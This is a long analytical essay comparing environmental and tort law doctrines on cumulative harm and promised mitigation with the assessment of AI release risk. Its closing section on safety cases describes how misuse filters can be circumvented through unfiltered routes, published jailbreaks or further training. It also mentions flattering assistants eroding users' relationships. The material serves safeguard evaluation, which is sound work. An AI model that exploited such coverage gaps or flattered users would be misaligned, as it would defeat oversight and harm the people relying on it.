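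The case did not directly concern accumulation, because the disputed effects came from projects that the railway might encourage, whereas the mines in Kleppe would all have affected the same region. The U.S. Supreme Court cited Kleppe with approval and did not overrule its requirement to consider pending proposals together. Duquesne Law School's *NEPA, Reconsidered* concludes that the ruling narrows the analysis of cumulative effects without eliminating it. Still, an agency that wants to ignore neighbouring projects can now quote the Court's statement that agencies need not address the effects of separate projects, and a challenger has to overcome the courts' strong deference to the agency.

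The line between one project and the next is also unclear. The Court said that a ski resort and houses built next door at the same time might count as a single project. Thomas v. Peterson, a 1985 Ninth Circuit case, involved a logging road into a roadless part of an Idaho forest. The Forest Service considered the future timber sales too speculative to study, but the court required it to assess the road and the sales together because the road's purpose was to reach the timber. That reasoning may still hold after Seven County, because the Forest Service controlled both the road and the sales, while the railway board controlled only the railway.

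Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) places the ruling in a period of "substantial uncertainty" for federal reviews. The national definition is gone and courts defer more to agencies, so whether anyone counts cumulative effects depends much more on each agency's procedures and willingness.

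### Salmon and the "slow slide into oblivion"

The Endangered Species Act is stricter, and bars federal agencies from taking actions that are likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. Before an agency acts, it consults a wildlife agency, which for salmon is the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). The wildlife agency gives its conclusion in a "biological opinion".

The leading case on past harm concerned federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. In 2000 NMFS found that the planned dam operations would jeopardise eight kinds of salmon and steelhead trout. It approved them anyway because it expected measures elsewhere, such as hatcheries and better habitat, to make up for the harm. A judge rejected NMFS's opinion in 2003 because some of those measures were not reasonably certain to happen.

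In 2004 NMFS issued a new opinion that found no jeopardy. NMFS had changed its method, and pointed to no improvement in the condition of the fish or in the effects of the dams. It included in its baseline a hypothetical operation of the dams that would be best for fish. It also treated parts of the real operation, such as those needed for irrigation, flood control and electricity, as unavoidable. It then asked whether the proposed operation was appreciably worse than this baseline, and would have considered the wider condition of the fish only if it was.

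The Ninth Circuit rejected this method in *Nat'l Wildlife Federation v. State of Idaho* (2008), which lawyers usually cite as *National Wildlife Federation v. NMFS*. The court reasoned that the method would let a species disappear gradually as long as each step was small enough, which it called a "slow slide into oblivion". For example, if an agency ignored any loss below 5%, ten projects that each killed 4% of the remaining fish would leave 66% of the original population. Small increases in risk from successive AI releases can accumulate in the same way.

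The court required NMFS to add the action's effects to the existing conditions and ask whether the total would push the species from precarious survival towards extinction. European habitat law similarly requires assessing a project in combination with others.

NMFS argued that this would make an agency responsible for harm that others caused and block every project once a species was in trouble. The court disagreed, because an action jeopardises a species only if it causes some new harm. An agency may therefore still do things that help the fish or leave them no worse off. Past harm shows how fragile the species has become, but it does not make the agency responsible for the part of the decline that others caused.

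The court also found that NMFS could not properly judge the effect on the species' recovery without knowing roughly how many fish had to survive the journey through the river. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis about AI has no comparable threshold.

The case's second holding concerned mitigation. NMFS had assumed that habitat would improve between 2010 and 2014, partly because the dam operators would install new structures to help young fish get past the dams. The operators had already installed some and said they were committed to more. The Ninth Circuit held that even a sincere general commitment could not offset certain and immediate harm without "specific and binding plans". There was no clear commitment of money or other resources. If the operators lacked the power to guarantee an improvement, NMFS had to leave it out of the analysis.

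This connects aggregate effects with proof, because counting a mitigation that never happens makes the total too low. The timing of the benefit also mattered for the river's salmon. They have short lives, and better conditions in the sixth year would not help fish that had died in the first five. In 2019 the federal wildlife agencies changed their rules so that mitigation included in a proposed action no longer needs an additional demonstration of binding plans. The change weakened this second holding but did not affect the court's reasoning about the slow slide.

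The dispute continued after the challengers won the argument about baselines. Environmental Law Reporter's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* summarises a later ruling in which a district court found that the 2014 opinion on the same dams, which relied on 73 measures to protect the fish, was also unlawful. A court can reject a bad calculation, but it usually sends the matter back to the same agency, which may then find another way to justify the conclusion it wanted.

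### When the total itself breaks a promise

In Yahey v. British Columbia (2021), the Blueberry River First Nations challenged the combined effect of many decisions, whereas the court in the salmon case reviewed one decision in light of what had happened before. The First Nations live in the north-east of the province and have rights under Treaty 8, which their ancestors joined in 1900. The Crown promised that they could continue to hunt, fish and trap as before, although it could take up some land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging.

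Over the following century the province authorised thousands of wells, roads, pipelines and logging areas, each of which took up little land. By the time of the trial, about 85% of the First Nations' claimed territory was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. The province argued that it would breach the treaty only if no meaningful ability to exercise the rights remained. Justice Burke of the province's Supreme Court instead asked whether development had significantly or meaningfully diminished the rights. She found that it had, and that the province had no adequate process for assessing or managing cumulative effects.

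The First Nations did not have to identify which permit had caused the breach, and perhaps no single permit had. If each permit is lawful on its own, challenges to individual permits might all fail while the land becomes unusable for hunting. The treaty protected a way of life that depended on the land as a whole, so the judge could compare that promise with the total effect on the land.

She declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that added to the breach, but suspended the declaration for six months, during which the two sides were to negotiate an enforceable way to assess and manage cumulative effects. The province did not appeal. In an initial agreement later in 2021, the two sides let 195 projects that already had permits go ahead and held back 20 others in areas of particular cultural importance. A January 2023 agreement limited new disturbance from oil and gas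 to 750 hectares a year and provided 200 million Canadian dollars for restoring land.

The limit on approvals therefore came with a duty to repair some of the past harm. In the salmon case, by contrast, the wildlife agency had to consider past harm, but a project could pass if it made nothing worse. A limit can also be very disruptive when a government discovers it late. In the province, companies with permits had to wait because of damage that others had done over decades. If the province had set an annual cap much earlier, it could have spread the restriction more evenly.

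### Several contributors to one injury

Unlike environmental permitting, which considers future effects, tort law decides who must compensate a person who has already been injured. It has its own difficulty when several sources contribute. A claimant normally has to prove that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's wrong. The claimant can't prove this if several defendants did the same thing and nobody can tell which of them caused the harm.

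The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, faced this problem in Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002). Several employers had exposed the workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Medical science could not establish whose asbestos had started the cancer, so each employer could say that it was probably not to blame. On the ordinary test, the workers would have received nothing, even though every employer had broken its duty.

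The judges made an exception, deciding it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the worker's risk of getting the disease. In 2006 the same court decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament quickly intervened so that a person with mesothelioma can recover full compensation from any responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others.

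Seven County and Fairchild treat causation in almost opposite ways. In Seven County, the railway case, it was not enough that the extra drilling depended on the railway. In Fairchild, the asbestos case, a worker did not even need to show that the cancer would not have happened without a particular employer. They differ partly because the Supreme Court wanted to keep impact statements manageable, while the House of Lords wanted to keep wrongdoers from escaping liability just because there were several of them.

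The asbestos rule is an answer to AI companies that excuse a release by pointing to a rival's model, since no employer in Fairchild could escape liability by pointing to the others. But English courts have kept the exception narrow and mostly applied it to this one disease. Each defendant must also have breached a duty. If two careful AI companies' models each supplied half of a dangerous procedure, the legal question would be different, because their contributions would differ in kind and it may be that neither company breached a duty. Compensation is also a poor response to a catastrophe that kills the claimants or bankrupts the company.

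### How far the analogy reaches

These older rules rest on legal duties that most AI releases do not trigger. NEPA and the salmon rule bind federal agencies, and Treaty 8 binds the Crown, so none of them binds a company that releases its own model. The court's reasoning about gradual harm can be persuasive in AI policy debates, but a judge could enforce it only if a statute, contract or other duty covered the release.

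AI releases usually have no public permit either. The environmental groups knew what the agencies had approved, could read the reasons and could ask a court to cancel the decision. Outsiders often learn of an AI release when the company announces it, and of an internal release later or not at all. If the US government's voluntary reviews became formal approvals, challengers would at least have a decision to contest. The disagreement within Seven County suggests how a legislature might draft an approval law. If officials could refuse a model only because of its own defects, they could say that the combined risk of other models was outside their authority. A law meant to control total risk would have to require officials to assess that risk and let them refuse a release because of it.

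The environmental cases also concern a particular river, forest or territory. An AI model can contribute to harm anywhere, and two models may affect the same victim even if their developers and users are on different continents. This difference is real, but US law has not always tied environmental review to a particular place. In 1973, in a case brought by the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a federal appeals court required the Atomic Energy Commission to write an impact statement for its whole programme to develop breeder reactors, long before companies had applied to build commercial plants. In Kleppe, the government accepted that its national coal-leasing programme needed its own statement. In both cases, the scope of a government programme determined what the agency had to study together.

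Nobody runs a single programme for releasing AI models, so an assessor would have to choose another boundary, which could be a kind of harm, such as deaths from engineered pathogens, or a shared component. The water dispute in Kleppe is a useful model for grouping by shared component. Mines that draw on one underground supply affect one another even if they are far apart, while neighbouring mines with separate supplies may not. Similarly, twelve products from different companies that share a filter may need a joint assessment more than twelve products from one company that have nothing important in common.

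Measurement is a more serious obstacle. Biologists can count salmon each year, and a court can look at a map of wells and roads, so decline is visible before the species or the way of life is gone. The chance of a sudden AI catastrophe may grow without leaving such evidence. The comparison works better for slow harms, such as the gradual effect of flattering assistants on their users' relationships, because researchers could in principle track them. For sudden catastrophes, a regulator would need substitute measures, such as a count of near misses.

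The salmon case drew a distinction that carries over quite well to AI. The Ninth Circuit put the existence of the dams in the baseline but not their operation, which the agencies could still change. NMFS could not treat operating choices that were up for approval as fixed. An open-weight model is like the existing dams, because its developer can't recall it. A model on a company's own servers is more like the dams' operation, because the company decides every day to keep it running and could restrict it or switch it off. If the company counts that model as part of the baseline when it assesses the next release, it leaves out a risk that it still controls.

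## When courts accept promised mitigation

In the salmon case, the Ninth Circuit refused to count habitat improvements because no specific and binding plans supported them. In other cases, US courts have accepted much weaker promises, while European courts demand more. A reviewer of an AI safety case must also decide how firm a commitment to require when a developer describes a filter or monitoring system it has not finished building.

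The people responsible for promised mitigation may never carry it out or may run out of money. The measure may also not work, or it may go unchecked. The legal tests differ in which of these failures they guard against.

### Discussing mitigation without promising it

US environmental review demands the least. In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. In its impact statement, the Forest Service recommended a resort for 8,200 skiers and predicted that most of the harm would come from development on private land in the valley below. Wood fires there would pollute the air, and buildings would take up land where mule deer spent the winter. The Forest Service thought the deer herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%.

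The Forest Service had no power over the valley, so it listed steps the county could take, such as limiting wood stoves and rezoning the deer's winter range. It called its mitigation proposals conceptual. It also predicted that the rezoning "will occur", although that was up to the county.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeals court ruling that the Forest Service could not rely on mitigation measures nobody had yet developed or assessed. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge the environmental consequences fairly. It doesn't have to write or adopt a complete plan, or obtain an assurance that third parties will act. The Court reasoned that because NEPA leaves the final decision to the agency, the Forest Service could have approved the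 proposed ski resort even if it expected the area's whole mule deer herd to disappear, as long as it had properly studied and disclosed that effect.

Readers still need a discussion of mitigation to judge how serious a harm is, because harm that a small payment would fix is less serious than harm that a vast sum would only reduce. Even with the permit, the developer needed approval for a detailed plan before starting construction, but the Court's reading of NEPA did not depend on that later check.

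### Asking whether it would work

Twenty years later, the Ninth Circuit required somewhat more in *South Fork Band v. DOI* (2009), a case about the expansion of a gold mine on Mount Tenabo in Nevada, a sacred site for the Western Shoshone. The company would pump out groundwater to keep the mine dry. The Bureau of Land Management, which approved the project, identified 50 springs and one creek as the most likely to dry up. It expected at least 15 springs not to recover within 100 years.

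The impact statement listed mitigation measures for the groundwater, but stated only that their chances of success "would depend on site-specific conditions and details of the mitigation plan". The court held that a discussion of mitigation must assess whether the measures can be effective. Without that assessment, readers can't tell whether the harm is avoidable.

The bureau replied that it could not predict exactly which springs would dry up, and would deal with problems as they arose. The court rejected this excuse and said that the bureau's assessment could be tentative, but had to give some idea, before mining began, of whether the springs could be saved. As an example of a good assessment, the court cited a case in which an agency had rated the effectiveness of each measure separately.

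The bureau had also declined to study air pollution from an ore-processing plant 70 miles away, partly because the plant had a state permit. The court held that another authority's permit could not replace the bureau's own analysis. An AI developer is in a similar position if it cites a supplier's certificate for a filter without examining how the filter performs in its own product.

An agency still only has to assess the measures, so it could rate every one as unlikely to work and approve the mine anyway. The ruling was also preliminary. The court found the tribes likely to win on this point and ordered an injunction until the bureau had done the missing work. The mine later went ahead. Since the Seven County decision of 2025, courts must defer more to agencies about the detail in an impact statement, so a judge might now accept a thinner assessment.

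### Mitigation that replaces the full study

Agencies can also use mitigation to avoid writing an impact statement. They first write a shorter environmental assessment. If it shows no significant effects, they issue a "finding of no significant impact." If the effects would be significant, the agency can add mitigation that brings them below that level and still issue the finding. How much scrutiny the project gets then depends on the mitigation. An AI company does something similar if it concludes that a model needs no further review because its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold.

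Courts have sometimes been stricter about these findings. The National Park Service had decided to allow more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska and study the effects on wildlife afterwards. In 2001, the Ninth Circuit said this was "exactly backwards" and required a full impact statement. The Park Service had too little evidence that its mitigation would work, and its plan to monitor harm would not prevent it.

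In its *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies on the Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011), the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) advised agencies not to promise mitigation unless they had the legal authority to ensure it and could expect to have the money for it. It also advised them to set measurable standards and make permits or funding conditional on the mitigation. If the money might run out, the agency should disclose this and assess the consequences. If a finding of no significant impact depended on the mitigation, disclosing the risk would still not justify going ahead without the money.

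CEQ also distinguished two kinds of monitoring. One checks whether the mitigation has been carried out, and the other whether it has the predicted benefit. For an AI filter, that means checking its coverage and its accuracy.

The guidance did not require an agency to restart its review if mitigation failed. It suggested a supplementary study if the agency still had decisions to make about the project. It also called on agencies to describe actual environmental conditions in later assessments, including the results of failed mitigation. Otherwise, the baseline for the next project could list a wetland as healthy because a developer had promised to restore it, even if the developer never did. Participants in an earlier CEQ discussion had complained that poor monitoring made it hard to address the cumulative effects of projects approved through short assessments.

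CEQ's 2011 guidance was not legally enforceable. In a 2024 rule, CEQ made parts of it binding, including a duty to prepare a monitoring and compliance plan when a finding of no significant impact relied on mitigation. The rule lasted less than a year before CEQ removed all its NEPA regulations. CEQ now marks the 2011 guidance as withdrawn on its web page, *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline records that CEQ withdrew 18 documents on 29 June 2026, probably including this one. CEQ may still reissue or replace some of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026).

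Agencies need less proof under CEQ's newer advice. The law firm King & Spalding notes that CEQ's template for agencies' own procedures defines mitigation without mentioning enforceable or mandatory measures. In April 2026 CEQ also replaced its guidance on categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. Agencies can now modify an action to keep it within an exclusion, an approach that Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* compares to the mitigated finding. When agencies create an exclusion, they may cite past assessments as evidence that such actions are usually harmless. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the new guidance drops the requirement that agencies check those assessments' predictions by monitoring what happened afterwards.

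### Specific and binding commitments

The Endangered Species Act leads to a stricter test than NEPA. In Robertson, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted NEPA with the act's duty to "insure" against jeopardy to a protected species. An agency can't meet that duty just by discussing how somebody might protect the species.

Center for Biological Diversity v. Rumsfeld (2002) concerned Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona. The base and the surrounding towns pumped groundwater that would otherwise feed the San Pedro River, home to a rare water plant and an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the base would not jeopardise either species, relying partly on a water plan that the Army had yet to write. The Army could have written the plan and still pumped too much water. A federal district court rejected the Service's conclusion, holding that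 mitigation must be reasonably specific, certain to occur and feasible, with deadlines or other enforceable obligations. Most importantly, it must address the threat to the species well enough to meet the Endangered Species Act's standard.

In 2012 the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a gas pipeline from Wyoming to Oregon. The wildlife agency had relied on a voluntary conservation plan that was separate from the project under review. The court held that the agency could not count the plan's benefits, because nobody could have enforced the plan under the act if the company had abandoned it.

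Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt (2020) concerned an oil project on an artificial island off Alaska's northern coast. The Fish and Wildlife Service had relied on polar bear protections that it described only in general terms and that did not yet bind the company. Citing the salmon case and Rumsfeld, the Ninth Circuit required a clear and definite commitment of resources and a detailed plan to offset the damage, rather than letting the agency "gesture at hopeful plans".

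The 2019 rule change removed the requirement for additional proof of binding plans, but it did not help the Fish and Wildlife Service because the court was reviewing a 2018 opinion. Under the 2019 rule, the wildlife agency treats mitigation included in a project like any other part of it. If the Army proposes a road with culverts that let fish through, the agency assumes that the Army will build both. The Army must still describe the culverts in enough detail for the agency to judge their effect. If the Army builds the road without them and this affects the fish, the review must be reopened.

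The weakness in this reasoning is that the Army wants the road but might be glad to save money on the culverts. The parts of a project that benefit its owner need less proof than the parts that benefit others. An AI company likewise has much more commercial reason to launch a model on time than to finish a filter that slows the model down and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

In 2024 the agencies revised their rules again so that they could require offsets for unavoidable harm to individual animals, but they kept the 2019 provision on binding plans. In November 2025 they proposed undoing much of the 2024 revision and returning to the 2019 approach, which includes that provision. A judge could still decide that the act itself requires a firm commitment, because in 2024 US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

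### No reasonable scientific doubt

EU law requires the most proof. Under Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive of 1992, authorities must assess any project likely to significantly affect a protected site, alone or in combination with other projects. They may approve it only after ascertaining that it will not harm the site's integrity, which roughly means the features and processes the site exists to protect.

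In the Waddenzee case (2004), the EU Court of Justice explained how sure authorities must be that an activity is harmless before they approve it. The Dutch government had for years issued annual licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area of tidal flats. Conservation groups argued that the dredges damaged the seabed and took food from birds. The Court held that authorities may approve such an activity only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that it will leave the site unharmed. Uncertainty therefore counts against the applicant, and if good evidence points both ways, the authority must refuse even if harm is less likely than not.

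Later cases applied the test to mitigation. In Briels (2014), a Dutch motorway project would have damaged protected meadows, and the authorities planned to create new ones elsewhere on the same site. The Court refused to count the new meadows when deciding whether the project would harm the site, because their benefits were hard to forecast and would become visible only years later.

In People Over Wind (2018), the Court also prevented developers from using mitigation to skip the full assessment. The case concerned a cable from an Irish wind farm that might pollute a river where rare pearl mussels live. Consultants had concluded that the planned protective measures made a full assessment unnecessary. The Court held that the authorities had to ignore those measures when deciding whether to require a full assessment, because otherwise nobody would examine them thoroughly. This is almost the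 opposite of US practice, in which promised mitigation can justify the shorter study.

A government may still approve a project that fails the EU test if no alternative exists and there are imperative reasons of overriding public interest, but it must then compensate for the damage. The law therefore allows some harmful projects if the government admits the harm and justifies it openly.

### Moorburg: a power station, an older plant and a fish ladder

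In 2008 the city of Hamburg approved a coal-fired power station at Moorburg, on the River Elbe. The plant would draw cooling water from the river and kill some of the fish that came in with it. Salmon and two kinds of lamprey swim past Moorburg on their way to protected sites upstream, so deaths at the plant could reduce the populations there.

The operator, Vattenfall, agreed to build a second fish ladder at the Geesthacht weir, about 30 kilometres upstream. A fish ladder is a channel that lets migrating fish get around a barrier. The authorities reasoned that the additional fish reaching their spawning grounds would make up for those the power station killed. They concluded that the project, with the ladder included, would not harm the protected sites.

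The European Commission sued Germany, and the Court decided the case (C-142/16) in April 2017. It found that the authorities' assessment contained no definitive data on the ladder's effectiveness. The authorities had conceded there that only several years of monitoring could confirm whether the ladder worked. They therefore could not have been free of reasonable doubt when they issued the permit.

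Germany pointed to the ladder's later performance and to the monitoring programme. The Court held that the evidence had to exist on the day of approval, so later good results could not justify the decision. The monitoring counted fish that got past the weir by the new ladder, but this did not show that the extra fish made up for those the power station killed. If 1,000 more fish used the ladder but the plant killed 1,500, the upstream sites could still end up with fewer fish. Similarly, a count of the requests that an AI filter blocks doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through.

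The other main dispute was about cumulative effects. A pumped-storage plant, which takes in river water and stores it in a reservoir, had operated at Geesthacht since 1958. Germany had not assessed its effects together with those of the new power station, and argued that a plant older than the directive was part of the existing environment. The Court disagreed, holding that a project counts if its effects combine with those of the new one, whenever it began. The Court dismissed a further complaint about a hydroelectric plant that had been planned for the weir but never went ahead.

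Hamburg made the harm look smaller by leaving out fish deaths at the old plant and by subtracting deaths that the ladder might not have offset. Suppose the river could lose 2,000 fish a year without harm to the protected sites, and that each year the new plant killed 1,500, the old plant killed 1,200 and the ladder added 1,000. A calculation with both errors would give a net loss of 500. Counting the old plant and giving no credit for the ladder would give a loss of 2,700. Correcting only the first error would give 1,700 and correcting only the second would give 1,500, so the project would still pass in either case.

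The judgment came more than eight years after the permit, when the power station had been operating commercially for two years. The station closed in 2021 under Germany's coal phase-out, so the ruling matters more as a precedent than for its effect on the fish.

### The Dutch nitrogen programme

Moorburg concerned one measure at one plant, but in the Netherlands thousands of permits relied on the same unproven cuts in nitrogen pollution. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry settles on heaths and bogs, where it helps common grasses crowd out rarer plants. Many protected sites already received more nitrogen than they could tolerate, so almost any new source could fail the EU test.

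In 2015 the Dutch government began a programme for 118 protected sites that worked like a risk budget. Officials assessed the combined effect of activities on each site in advance, instead of judging each farm or road from scratch. They forecast how much nitrogen pollution would fall, partly because of cleaner farming, and planned work to restore the sites. They then let new activities use part of the expected improvement. Projects that added up to 1 mole (14 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year generally needed no permit. Many only had to notify the authorities, and the smallest didn't have to do even that.

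In a hypothetical case, a heath can tolerate 1,000 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year and receives 1,500. The government expects a reduction of 100 and gives 50 of it to new farms and roads. If the forecast is right, the heath ends up with 1,450. If the real reduction is only 30, it receives 1,520, which is more than before the programme began, and by then the new farms already exist.

Environmental groups challenged permits for several farms, and the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, referred the case to the EU Court of Justice (C-293/17). In November 2018 the Court accepted that authorities could assess many projects together in advance, including small ones that would need no individual permit. But the joint assessment had to leave no reasonable scientific doubt that each project would not harm the protected sites. Authorities could not count future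 pollution reductions or restoration work unless the benefits were certain at the time of the assessment. The Court added that where a site was already in poor condition, the scope for approving more pollution was "necessarily limited".

On 29 May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the programme failed this test. The assessment had counted benefits before they were certain, including benefits from restoration work that was needed just to stop the sites from getting worse. The government could no longer use the programme to grant permits, and the exemption for small contributions was invalid.

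Permits no longer open to challenge remained valid, but pending applications stopped. According to press reports, about 18,000 construction and infrastructure projects were at risk. Some 3,600 businesses, mostly farms, had followed the rules by submitting a notification but lacked a permit they now needed. Most still had none years later. The government cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres per hour and used part of the resulting reduction in nitrogen deposition to approve housing and a few road projects.

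The government then made a similar mistake. A 2021 law exempted construction work from nitrogen permits, on the basis that a package of other measures would reduce pollution over time. In November 2022, in a case about Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea, the Council of State ruled that the exemption also relied on uncertain benefits. The court let Porthos go ahead the following year, after accepting a separate assessment of its small and temporary emissions. In December 2024 the Council of State made it harder for businesses to use spare room in their old permits for new activities. The spare room counts as mitigation, and businesses can't use it if protected sites need that reduction in pollution to recover.

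Assessing the farms together was an advantage over assessing each one alone, and the EU Court accepted that part of the programme. The programme failed because the reductions it relied on were only forecasts. An AI regulator would take the same risk if it approved twenty models this year because it expected a better filter to be ready next year.

### How the tests compare

| Test | Documented | Binding | Funded | Shown effective | Monitored |
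|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson (1989) | Yes, as a discussion | No | No | No | No |
| South Fork (2009) | Yes | No | No | Assessed, even if tentatively | No |
| US guidance of 2011, now withdrawn | Yes, with measurable standards | Recommended | Recommended | Predicted in advance | Recommended in important cases |
| US endangered-species cases | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes | Must address the threat | No separate rule |
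| US endangered-species rule since 2019 | Yes, as part of the project | No extra proof | No extra proof | Wildlife agency judges the likely effect | No separate rule |
| EU habitat law | Yes | No separate rule, but the benefit must be certain | No separate rule, but the benefit must be certain | Beyond reasonable scientific doubt | Cannot replace proof at approval |

The US endangered-species cases focus on whether the mitigation will happen. EU law also requires near-certainty that it will work, which is much harder to establish for a new measure. Vattenfall could sign a contract to build a fish ladder, but that would not establish how many lampreys would use it.

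### The case for accepting less proof

Requiring strict proof takes time, and a useful project may be lost while people argue about a side effect. In Robertson, the Forest Service would have had to wait for the county to finish planning how to control growth around a proposed ski resort before deciding whether to allow it. Commenters on CEQ's draft guidance warned that detailed planning requirements might also lead agencies and companies to offer less mitigation. CEQ replied that the environment would benefit if they avoided the paperwork by designing less harmful projects.

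Some measures can also only be tested properly in use. Nobody can be certain that fish will use a ladder until it is in the river, and an AI company learns how people attack a filter partly by watching them try. A rule that credits only proven measures favours old measures over new ones. Environmental agencies therefore often prefer adaptive management, in which they approve a project, measure the results and adjust the mitigation. If the harm develops slowly and the agency can reverse its decision, this approach may protect the environment better than a long study based on guesses.

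But learning by doing requires measuring the results, and agencies often did not measure them. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) noted that agencies did not always carry out their mitigation plans and, when they did, might not monitor the results or publish them. In 2001, a National Research Council committee found that the US programme for replacing destroyed wetlands was not meeting its goal of preventing a net loss of wetland functions.

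The approver also needs the power to act on bad results. The Bureau of Land Management could not have refilled the springs on Mount Tenabo for a century, even if it had seen them drying up. With AI, learning by doing is more reasonable for limited accidents that end when the company switches a model off than for leaked pathogen recipes or open-weight models.

Applying a strict test late also causes harm, as it did for thousands of Dutch farmers. The delay there came largely because the government had granted approvals for four years and then had to stop abruptly, and a slower start might have done less harm. One compromise is to approve new activity only after measuring the reduction that makes room for it. The Dutch programme could have waited for nitrogen levels to fall by 30 moles before allocating 15 of them to new farms. For AI, a regulator could let a company serve 10,000 users with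 a new filter and allow a wider release only after tests on real traffic showed that the filter worked.

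## How a mitigation claim is documented and tested in a safety case

Before anyone can test whether a filter works, the developer has to state exactly what it must do. "The filter blocks dangerous biology requests" is too vague, because it could describe a filter that stops 99% of such requests, or one that stops 60% and doesn't check traffic from the phone app.

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which set out five steps for a developer. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence on whether they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan justify relying on them. As with a risk threshold, the developer should set the requirement before it knows the results.

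### One claim, written out in full

The company in the earlier invented example sells access to a chat model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Its record for the filter might look like this:

| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter misses no more than 1.5% of disguised requests for help with a listed set of pathogens |
| Coverage | Every request, answer and uploaded file on the website, the phone app and the service for business customers |
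| Threat | People with some training in biology, alone or in small groups, who ask the model for help |
| Result | The filter missed 60 of 6,000 test requests, or 1% |
| Testers | An outside firm that did not help build the filter and wrote its own requests |
| Conditions | One version of the model, one version of the filter, one sensitivity setting and eight languages |
| Owner | A named manager, who must approve any change to the filter or its setting |
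| Withdrawal | A new model version, a new route to the model or a published way around the filter suspends the claim until someone repeats the tests |

The claimed limit is higher than the measured rate to allow for chance variation in the test results. Sixty misses in 6,000 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.8% to 1.3%, so a limit of 1.5% leaves a small margin. That range applies only to requests like the ones the testers wrote.

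The company needs the filter because earlier tests showed that the model has the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for explicit mitigations at that point. The filter addresses only the threat of people asking the model for help. Thieves who copied the model could run it without the filter, so the company has to make a separate claim about security, with its own tests and owner.

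Other kinds of mitigation need different entries. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes methods that remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data or by making the model "unlearn" it afterwards. Coverage is easier to show for these methods because every copy of the model includes the change. The conditions under which they work are harder to establish, since anyone who can train the model further may be able to restore the ability.

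A good test result most easily goes out of date when the conditions behind it change. A newer model may be able to process a code or rare language that the old one could not, so requests that once got no useful answer now get one, even though nobody has changed the filter. Staff may also lower the filter's sensitivity after students complain that it blocks their homework. The company should therefore record how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because if that number is high, somebody will probably want to change the setting on which the test result depends.

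The tests themselves can contain mistakes that go unnoticed for months. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether a testing firm that discovers a wrongly configured test could tell its customers which of their results were affected. Its proposed solution comes from software maintenance, where engineers record which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed. With such a record, the firm could withdraw only the affected results.

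A clear withdrawal rule helps when staff have to act fast. UK AISI gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak posted on social media, which can consult the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. Under the rule in the table, a published way around the filter suspends the claim at once, and the company has to decide what to do with the release while the claim is suspended. The supplier of a shared filter also has to know which companies use it so that it can warn them all.

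### Two checks, and traffic that reaches neither

Suppose the company adds a second check, a program that reads the whole conversation and looks for signs of a dangerous project. On its own, it misses 5% of dangerous requests. The share that gets past both checks depends on how the two are related and on how much traffic they see:

| Situation | Dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Both checks see everything and miss requests independently | 1% × 5% = 0.05% |
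| Both see everything, but the second misses half of what the first misses | 1% × 50% = 0.5% |
| 4% of requests reach neither check, and the misses are independent | 4% + (96% × 0.05%) = 4.05% |
| 4% reach neither, and the second misses half of what the first misses | 4% + (96% × 0.5%) = 4.48% |

A company that multiplied the two miss rates and left out the rest would report 0.05% when the true figure could be about 90 times higher. Improving the filter so that it missed 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the third row only from 4.05% to just over 4%. Connecting the missing 4% of traffic would lower it to 0.05%.

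Even 4% may be too low, because it was calculated as if people with dangerous requests use the same routes as everybody else. Someone who finds out that the phone app has no filter will send all their requests through it.

The company can measure coverage by comparing the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter read. If the model answered 10 million yesterday and the filter read 9.6 million, 400,000 bypassed it. The first number has to come from the servers that run the model. If the filter misses requests from the phone app, a count taken at the website would miss them too, and the two totals would match despite the gap. Staff can also send a harmless marked request through every known route each day and check that the filter stops it.

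To test whether the two checks fail independently, the company can run the second check on the 60 requests that the filter missed. If the second check has an overall miss rate of 5% and fails independently, it should miss about three of them. If it has the same weaknesses as the filter, perhaps because the same team trained both on the same examples, it might miss 30. Testing the second check separately would not reveal this, since its overall miss rate could be the same either way.

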